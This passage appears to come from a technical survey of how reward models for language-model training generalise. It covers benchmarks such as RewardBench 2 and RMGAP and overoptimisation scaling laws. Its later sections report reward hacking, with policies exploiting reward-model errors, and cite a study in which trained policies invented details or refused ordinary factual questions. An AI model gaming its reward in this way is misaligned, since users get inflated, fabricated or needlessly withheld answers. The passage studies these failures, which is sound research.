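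Mao and colleagues use a condition from information theory, which requires the preference implied by the prompt-related part to share no information with the model's average preference over prompts. Among the splits that satisfy this, they choose the one whose prompt-related part carries the most information. A simple search finds the right value for each pair, without a second model. They average probabilities, not rewards, because a few extreme rewards could distort the result. Suppose one response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the other scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The first response has the higher average reward, 1,000 against 0.999, even though the second is better on 99.9% of prompts.

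The split depends on which prompts count as possible and how likely each one is. Nobody can compute these probabilities for most public datasets, so Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. If the original prompt had all the weight, the entire margin would count as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part as a score because the two parts may not simply add together in a real reward model.

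### Training on the prompt-dependent part

They use the split to choose training pairs instead. At each step, the model trains only on pairs whose prompt-free margin is below a moving threshold. The rest return to the pool, and the model may train on them later. For example, if the model has started to reward length, pairs whose preferred response is longer have a large prompt-free margin and are temporarily left out. The remaining pairs, whose preferred response is shorter, counteract this bias.

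Mao and colleagues tested this on a deliberately biased dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time. Their method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% under standard training to 55.8%. They also copied half of the pairs in a dataset, added an instruction to make the answer as short or as long as possible, and reversed the label to match. The new labels were reasonable, but adding these pairs reduced a standard reward model's accuracy from 52.0% to 46.4%. Their method brought it back to 51.6%, partly by giving priority to the original pairs, and RewardBench doesn't test instructions about length, so the model may not have learned to follow them.

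The gains were larger with ordinary data. After training on 300,000 pairs from a public collection, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B scored 82% on RewardBench with the new method and 72% with standard training. One built on Mistral 7B scored 75% and 66%. An earlier method called RRM, which adds artificial pairs with mismatched prompts, reached 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral. The new method also helped reward models trained on a smaller dataset pick the best of 32 answers, with a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval of 44.7%, compared with 35.8% for standard training.

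Higher benchmark accuracy doesn't prove that a reward model relies less on style. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) includes a more direct test of its remedy, a network called a prompt decoder. A language model rewrites the preferred responses in a different style while keeping the facts, and the researchers measure how the decoder handles the rewrites.

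### Why implicit reward models depend more on exact wording

Razin and colleagues identified another shortcut, which is the particular words in a response. They argue that implicit reward models, whose rewards come from a language model's own probabilities, rely on it more than explicit ones. Their argument starts from what a single training step on one pair does to the reward of an unseen response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. If only the explicit model's final scoring vector changes, the effect is

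$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\,(1-P)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y},\; h_{x, y^+} - h_{x, y^-} \big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ is the probability the model gave to the labelled winner. The words of the new response enter only through its hidden representation $h_{\bar x, \bar y}$. Such representations tend to encode meaning, so a response that means the same as the winner should gain reward even if it has no words in common with it.

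An implicit model can fail when new responses use different words from the training responses, even if the meanings are similar. Suppose the model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", then tested on "Sure" against "Never". A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the hidden representations are fixed, training raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but does not change the scores of "Sure" and "Never". The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays the same, and their implicit rewards stay tied. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-word responses and fixed representations, an implicit model's accuracy on unseen words stays at 50% however long it trains. An explicit model can rank the same pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

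With longer responses, an implicit reward model can rank a pair wrongly instead of scoring it as a tie. Making one wording more probable takes probability away from other wordings that would fit in the same place, so training can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the winner. Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, four that disagree, and paraphrases of each, then trained four small language models as both explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%.

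Results on realistic data are mixed. The explicit and implicit models trained on RewardMATH were equally accurate on its unseen problems. On RewardBench's mathematics section, which Razin and colleagues treat as a change of wording within the same subject, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, which strongly supports the claim that implicit models are more sensitive to rewording. But among the models trained on UltraFeedback, paraphrasing and translating the responses lowered the implicit models' accuracy by only 4.4 points, about half as much as the explicit models'. The implicit models ended up less accurate only because they had started lower. Razin and colleagues explain the low starting point by the same mechanism, since even ordinary test responses use different words from those in training. That is plausible, but it means the UltraFeedback results don't show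 that implicit models are more sensitive to rewording in particular.

Further experiments ruled out two simpler explanations for the gap between implicit and explicit reward models. An implicit reward depends on the model's internal state at every word, and it subtracts the log probability under a reference model. The gap remained when explicit models used the states at every word, and when implicit models had no reference. The graph experiment showed that a need to generate good answers doesn't explain the gap either. The theory doesn't explain why implicit models did better on mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback. Sensitivity to wording might give explicit models no advantage there, but it wouldn't put them behind.

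The mechanism suggests that a change of prompts is less of a problem for implicit models than a change of responses. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li, under similar assumptions, that implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training, though in practice they seldom are.

### Preserving the language model's hidden representations

If explicit reward models generalise through hidden representations, training that damages those representations should hurt them on new data. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, had worked from this idea a year earlier. An explicit reward model starts with a random scoring vector, and fitting the network to it can distort what the language model learned in pretraining. Their remedy keeps the original text output alongside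 the reward output and trains both, using a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

In the simplest and most reliable version, the second loss trains the network to generate the preferred responses. These are the accuracies for reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on a collection called Unified-Feedback:

| Training pairs | Training method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
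|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The second loss added 1 to 3 points on held-out pairs from the training collection and 2 to 8 points on the two unfamiliar datasets. On both unfamiliar datasets, a model trained with the text loss on a tenth of the data beat standard training on all of it. But keeping the hidden representations fixed and training only the output layers on the 400,000 pairs was worse than standard training, scoring 66.4% on HHH-Alignment and 69.5% on MT-Bench. The pretrained representations evidently need some adjustment before they can support preference judgements, which limits how far a theory that assumes fixed representations can apply.

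Yang and colleagues started from a stronger baseline and saw a smaller gain. With Llama 3 8B and a public collection of about 700,000 pairs, the text loss raised the RewardBench score from 84.7% to 87.0%. The 84.7% came from an existing reward model with the same base model and data. It is higher than the 82% that Mao and colleagues reached with their new method and 300,000 pairs, so the 10-point gain in Mao and colleagues' work may be partly due to a weak baseline.

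*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) attributes reward models' poor performance on new responses to hidden states that vary too much and so make the scores uneven. In its reinforcement learning experiment with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's answers became 40% shorter while its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7%. This suggests that the reward model no longer relied heavily on length.

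## Do benchmark scores predict accuracy on new prompts?

Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to a reward model's accuracy on new prompts. RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models and is the most widely used. The public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranks 93.7% of its pairs correctly, but matched only 57% of people's votes in a set of coding comparisons. Newer benchmarks use less familiar prompts, and they differ in which reward models they rank highest.

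### RewardBench 2 and the problem of reused prompts

RewardBench takes its prompts from existing tests of language models, which can inflate a reward model's score. The prompts may be in the reward model's training data, and a memorised pair of responses is easier to judge. The underlying language model may also have memorised the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some base models (language models fresh from pretraining) could reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. The study did not cover reward models, but a reward model built on such a language model might recognise a correct answer that it could not otherwise judge. Developers can also overfit a benchmark without training on it if they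 try many versions of a model and release the one with the highest score.

People use reward model benchmarks to predict how well a reward model will work in practice, which they usually measure with standard language model tests. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also point out in *RewardBench 2* that if the benchmark and those tests share prompts, the overlap may explain part of any correlation between their scores.

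RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions people had asked a chatbot. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with 20 common language model tests to make sure none overlapped. The prompts fall into six sections, covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and "ties", where several answers are equally good. In every section except ties, each item has one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time on these items, compared with 50% on RewardBench, where each item has only two responses.

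Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports both scores for many public models. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 fell from 94.3% to 75.3%.

Much of this fall could come from the format. Outside the ties section, each item contains three pairs, and the reward model fails the item if it ranks any of them wrongly. A model that fails 24.7% of items ranks one to three pairs wrongly in each of those items, so its accuracy on pairs is between 75.3% and 91.8%. That is 2.5 to 19 points below the 94.3% on RewardBench. *RMGAP* reports both measures for the same responses and shows that the format can have a large effect. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on pairs but 49.2% at picking the best of four.

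The new items are also harder by design. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 96.9% on safety but 37.5% on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using the letter u. These comparisons change the format, difficulty and novelty of the prompts all at once, so they can't show how much of the fall in scores comes from novelty.

Some indirect evidence suggests that familiarity with RewardBench had helped. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks were more closely correlated for reward models they had trained themselves than for public models. They take this as a possible sign that developers had tuned the public models to RewardBench. The correlation was 0.97 across 17 of their own models, but some of these were deliberately bad models trained on reversed labels, which would strengthen any correlation.

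Liu and colleagues compared 31 public reward models and found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks. The smallest model they trained, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 85.2% on RewardBench, nine points below Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. But it matches 65.3% of the human votes in a test drawn from Chatbot Arena, compared with 63.6% for the Skywork model.

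RewardBench 2 scores predict performance well for one use of reward models, choosing among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, then graded the answers that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The average grade of a reward model's chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning, partly because it mattered whether the reward model's training prompts matched the prompts used to train the policy. Two reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data scored 66% and 67% on RewardBench 2. When Malik and colleagues used each one to train a policy on prompts from a different collection, Tulu, the policies averaged 58.5 and 57.0 on nine tests. Reward models trained on the Tulu data scored only 50% to 60% on RewardBench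 2, but the policies trained with them averaged about 60. All the reward models started from the same language model, but the two collections also differ in their responses and labels, so the prompts may not fully explain the difference.

### A competition between reward models

A fixed benchmark becomes familiar once it is public. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, propose a test that generates new cases each time and spends the judging effort only on cases where reward models disagree. It works as follows:

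1. Luo and colleagues pool prompts from six language model benchmarks, including school mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A language model rewrites them into more varied and complex versions, to reduce the chance that reward models have seen them. Each run uses 1,000 prompts.
2. Five language models, drawn from a pool of 20, answer each prompt. Five answers make ten pairs, so there are 10,000 pairs in total.
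3. Ten reward models score every answer.
4. Each reward model's scores are stretched or squeezed to run from 0 to 1, since different models use different scales.
5. For every two reward models, the method selects the ten pairs of answers on which they disagree most. Ten reward models make 45 match-ups, and so 450 selected pairs.
6. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decides which answer is better. A reward model wins a point if it agrees with the judge and its opponent does not.

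A Bradley–Terry model then turns the points into a ranking, with reward models in the place of responses.

The rescaling and the measure of disagreement between reward models $A$ and $B$ are

$$r'(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad D = \Big|\big[r'_A(x,y_1) - r'_A(x,y_2)\big] - \big[r'_B(x,y_1) - r'_B(x,y_2)\big]\Big|$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores the model gives to any answer. One selected prompt asks what will happen if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave the shorter answer 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, a margin of 0.588. Another reward model, ArmoRM, gave them 0.596 and 0.745, a margin of −0.149. The disagreement is therefore 0.737. The judge preferred the longer answer, so ArmoRM won the point.

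The table lists the ten reward models in the order of the competition, with their RewardBench 2 scores and their accuracy on RMGAP pairs where available.

| Reward model | Agreement with judge | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% | 75.8% | – |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 76.7% | – |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3% | – | – |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 73.9% | 67.3% |
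| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 48.3% | 66.5% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | 73.1% | 64.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 78.4% | 70.0% |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 36.7% | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% | 74.7% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 84.1% | 68.0% |

The model with the highest RewardBench 2 score finished last in Luo and colleagues' competition, behind an OpenAssistant model from 2023. They repeated the competition five times with different prompts and language models, and most reward models kept their rank or moved by one place, so sampling chance doesn't explain the result.

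### Why 24.9% is not an accuracy

The percentages are best read as win rates, because they cover only the pairs on which a model disagreed most strongly with another reward model. When two models prefer different answers, exactly one of them can agree with the judge, so the figures must average 50% however good the models are. The ten in the table average 49.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that reversing its rankings would make it more accurate overall.

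A win rate can be extreme even when two reward models are equally accurate. Suppose two models each rank 9,500 of the 10,000 pairs correctly, but one of them is confidently wrong on all ten selected pairs. That model would score 0% and the other 100%. The competition can identify the model that makes the more flagrant errors, but it doesn't measure how common those errors are.

The rescaling also affects which errors the contest reveals. If a reward model's scores run from −10 to 10, a margin of 4 becomes 0.2. If the model also gives one garbled answer a score of −90, the same margin shrinks to 0.04, even though the ranking of the other answers hasn't changed. The range also includes score differences between prompts, which Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary. A model with a few extreme scores, or with very different average scores on different prompts, therefore has small rescaled margins,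 and its opponent's largest margins mostly determine which pairs enter the contest.

This may have exposed the Skywork V2 models more than others. Luo and colleagues describe five selected pairs in detail. A V2 model lost in all five, and in four it had the larger rescaled margin. Five chosen examples are weak evidence, but a different rescaling, such as dividing by each model's typical margin within a prompt, could select different pairs and might change the ranking.

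Replacing the judge with another leading AI model would probably change little. On 200 selected pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 95%, with GLM-4-Plus on 96%, and with the majority vote of three researchers on 94.5%. Annotators in the RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues cite agreed far less often, so most of the selected pairs probably have one clearly better response.

But judges can agree because they share a preference. In three of the five detailed examples, the judge preferred the more comprehensive answer, and Luo and colleagues describe the losing model's choice as a bias towards short answers. They acknowledge that the shorter lemming answer was factually correct. A user who wanted a quick reply might have preferred it, as might a judge told to value brevity. The actual instructions listed both conciseness and depth, and the judge had to decide how to weigh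 them.

Training on the judge's verdicts improved performance on RewardBench 2 only slightly. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 selected pairs and report that its overall score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. However, the six section scores they give after fine-tuning average 58.0%, which would make the gain about one point.

### Prompts written to fit different styles

RMGAP, the test mentioned earlier in which each prompt suits one of four responses, does not depend on which style is better in general. It was released in May 2026 and has 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The responses differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each of which has five levels. Any two responses must differ by at least eight levels in total. For example, the formal and chatty definitions of armed robbery differ by 17.

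The original requests come from existing benchmarks, but the test's prompts are new and usually describe a situation or a reader. Language models paraphrased every prompt twice, bringing the total to 13,164. Two AI reviewers checked the responses and prompts, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a fifth of the instances. For mathematics and code, automatic checks confirmed that the responses were correct, so that correctness would not reveal which response was preferred.

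This design cancels out any fixed preference. Suppose a reward model always scores the longer response higher. It will rank the pair correctly when the longer response suits the prompt and wrongly when the shorter one does, so its accuracy will be exactly 50%. The same applies to a fixed preference for formal language or for a particular language model's style. Only what Mao and colleagues call the prompt-related part of a reward can raise the score above chance.

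The best of the 24 reward models in the test, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly. Some of the 24 are the same language model with different scoring instructions. Qwen3-235B, a language model about 30 times larger, was no more accurate, reaching 69.77% when asked to rank all four responses at once. It was also much more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, producing the same ranking for all three versions of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the smaller reward model.

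On RMGAP, an explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 series scored 62.7%, while an implicit one built on the same language model scored 55.4%. The explicit model was ahead in all four subject areas, including reasoning. Some of the lowest scores are harder to interpret. For example, accuracy was as low as 30% when a language model graded each response separately from 1 to 10. This doesn't mean that the model usually preferred the wrong response, because RMGAP counts ties as errors and whole-number grades produce many ties.

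### How both rankings can be right

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B leads RMGAP but came seventh of ten in the competition. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is second among the explicit models on RMGAP, with 68.0%, but came last in the competition. Only four reward models were in both tests, and their RMGAP scores span five points, so the reversal is smaller than the ranks make it look.

The two tests also measure different abilities. RMGAP measures how well a reward model adapts to what a prompt requires, averaged over all its items. The competition measures which reward model agrees with the judge's general standard of quality, on the few pairs where two models differ most. A reward model might score brief answers higher by default but long ones higher when the prompt requires detail. It would do well on RMGAP, where the prompt indicates the style and fixed preferences cancel out, but badly in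 the competition if the prompts left the style open and the judge favoured thorough answers. The Skywork V2 models may behave this way, but there are too few published examples to confirm it.

RMGAP is closer to the task of ranking replies to users who state what they want, while the competition is more relevant when a few confidently wrong scores could do a lot of damage. Neither replaces testing a reward model on the kind of prompt it will score.

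The reward model with the higher RewardBench 2 score can be the worse one for legal tasks. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of responses to legal tasks in Chinese, with labels checked by people. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.1% and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.9%, although the Llama version had scored almost six points higher on RewardBench 2. The underlying language models probably account for much of the difference. When Huang and colleagues asked ordinary chat models of the same size to judge the pairs, they found a similar gap, with Qwen3-8B scoring 75.7% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 67.4%.

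### Agreement with human votes varies by subject

An average can also hide large differences between subjects. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with people's votes on pairs of responses, leaving out ties. One was again the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the other was a proprietary model from LM Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena.

| Subject | Pairs | Public model | Proprietary model |
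|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

Because these samples are small, the public model's 95% margin of error is about 7 points on coding and 8 on mathematics, and its coding score is barely distinguishable from chance. But sampling error would not easily explain the 13.5-point difference between coding and mathematics. Over all 891 pairs, the public model agreed with about 62% of votes, compared with 70.6% in the Chatbot Arena test that Liu and colleagues used. Even a score based on human votes may therefore not predict accuracy on another sample of votes.

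The proprietary model correctly predicted many more of the votes than the public model did, so the votes are not too inconsistent to predict. Its lead of nearly 17 points on coding could have several causes. It has 32 billion parameters to the public model's 8 billion, so some pairs may be beyond the smaller model's capacity. It was also trained on more than five million human preferences. If many came from similar users, the distribution shift was larger for the public model, which may have learned a different preference rule. And if voters often judge code by its appearance without running it, some votes are label noise, which the proprietary model may have learned to reproduce. Measuring how much each cause contributes would take further experiments, such as running the code to correct the votes and training models of both sizes on the same data.

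## What happens when training the policy changes the responses?

As a policy trains against a reward model, its average score keeps rising, but the true quality of its responses often improves at first and then levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation and first measured it systematically in 2022. A scaling law from September 2026 relates how much the responses can improve to the amount of preference data.

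### How optimisation selects for errors

Suppose one response in 1,000 from the initial policy is padded with irrelevant references, and a reward model scores all such responses far too high. A held-out set of 1,000 preference pairs would contain only about two padded responses, so the error would hardly affect accuracy on that set. Now suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses to each prompt and returns only the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. On 63% of prompts, at least one of the 1,000 responses is padded and a padded response gets the highest score, so the share of padded responses that users see rises from 0.1% to 63%.

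Reinforcement learning reaches such responses step by step. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the policy generates several responses to a prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

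Suppose four responses deserve rewards of −1, 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model gives the first one 3. The group average rises from 0 to 1, so the first response's advantage changes from −1 to +2 and the second's from +1 to 0. The update makes the bad response more probable and no longer reinforces the good one. The policy then writes responses like the bad one more often, which gives later updates more chances to reinforce them.

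Ono and colleagues calculate how much the reward model's final scoring vector would have to change to flip the sign of each advantage. Their method gives less weight to responses whose advantage would flip after a small change. It produced better policies than the alternatives in most of their summarisation and chat experiments, but it can miss a mistaken advantage that is large.

Some reward model errors do no harm under optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds a constant to every true reward. The ranking of responses stays the same, so best-of-n sampling still finds the best one. Errors cause overoptimisation when they favour some responses over others.

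### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The usual measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the initial policy $\pi_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This divergence is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the log ratio that also defines an implicit reward. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If every response the new policy produces has become ten times as probable, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.6 nats for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. In the example above, 5.9 nats was enough to make a one-in-a-thousand response the usual one.

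Reinforcement learning usually penalises the policy in proportion to its KL divergence from the initial model. This penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. A policy can also change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the reward score.

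### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled the training pairs for smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and scored the policies optimised against them.

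As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gain in gold reward closely followed these formulas for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats and falls back to zero at 25 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

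Label noise can't explain the fall, because every label matched the gold model's ranking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute it mainly to the policy leaving the reward model's training distribution. They reason that if a score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, a higher score would always imply a higher expected true reward. With equal variances, a response scoring 3 above average would have an expected true reward 1.5 above average, so the score would exaggerate a real improvement. A fall requires a different kind of noise, or errors concentrated in the responses the policy moves towards.

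Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation against them did less damage. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs were equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data. Policy size made little difference, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

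*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to DPO and related methods. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

### When quality levels off instead of falling

More recent experiments show that gold reward does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a KL penalty against reward models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty. Their gold reward was the average of two Skywork V2 models' scores, so "true quality" here means that average.

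Wang and colleagues also showed that two equally accurate reward models can make a policy worse in different ways. One was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers then asked the trained policies ordinary factual questions, along with questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist.

| Initial policy | Trained against | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
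|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | – | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama reward model | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | – | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to specific details stated confidently, and the Llama one to responses that looked diligent, such as those explaining how to look up an answer. Made-up details were already common, so they increased only modestly, but refusing to answer was mostly new. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not predict either change.

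Response quality can still fall during training in current systems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on rubrics (lists of grading criteria) and tested the policy on questions that differed from the training ones. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score being optimised climbed to 72%.

By contrast, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found no overoptimisation on tasks with an answer key. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The run was short, and a judge has fewer ways to err when every answer is either right or wrong.

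### Refitting the reward model to the new responses

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracked a reward model's accuracy as training changed the policy. In a toy task, the policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked the initial policy's choices well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward eventually fell too. A network that can't represent the whole reward function fits it best where the training data are densest.

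Their remedy retrains the reward model on the same labels but gives each pair a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write than the initial policy therefore count for more. The language experiments used a strongly flattened version of these weights because the raw ratios vary too much. In one summarisation run, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 59.6% with standard training to 71.7%. However, the method also restarts the KL penalty from the current policy at each stage. With this change alone, the win rate reached 67.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a better reward model.

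Collecting new labels on the policy's own responses is a more direct remedy, but more expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold reward. They assumed, but didn't test, that their constants stay the same from round to round.

### A limit set by divergence and data

The 2022 study found no equally clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of preference data. It therefore left open how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this with a simplified model. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt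 with probability $p$. The policy sees $M$ comparisons between responses in the pool, receives a prompt and chooses a relevant response. Its average gain in true reward over the initial policy, $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence the policy may have from the initial one.

The first term limits the gain because raising the average reward requires the policy to diverge from the initial policy. The initial policy does not use the rewards to select responses, so the rewards of its responses are normally distributed around their average. Shifting the whole distribution raises that average by $g$ with the least divergence, $g^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. A divergence of $K$ nats therefore allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

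The second term limits the gain because the comparisons cover only some responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of them yields no gain on average. The most the policy can do is pick the best relevant response in the comparisons. The expected maximum of $N$ independent normal values exceeds their mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which gives the second term with $N = 2pM$. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response with average reward.

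If $\sigma = 1$, $M = 300{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$, the data contain about 6,000 relevant responses, and the gain can't exceed $\sqrt{2\ln 6001}$, or about 4.2. If $p = 0.001$ instead, the data contain about 600, and the limit is about 3.6. The data term sets the limit once the divergence budget exceeds 8.7 nats in the first case and 6.4 in the second. Moving the policy further can't raise the limit and may expose more of the reward model's errors.

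The bound holds however the data are used, and an actual reward model may fall well short of it. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a fixed fraction of a similar limit if $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. This expression is 7.7 in the first example and 0.8 in the second, so the guarantee doesn't cover the second.

### How preference data carry over between prompts

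In this model, $p$ determines how useful comparisons made for one prompt are for another. If $p$ were 1, every response would suit every prompt, and all the data would be useful for any prompt. If $p$ is tiny, nearly all the comparisons concern responses that don't suit the new prompt. Because $p$ and $M$ appear only as a product, reducing $p$ tenfold lowers the limit as much as losing nine-tenths of the data.

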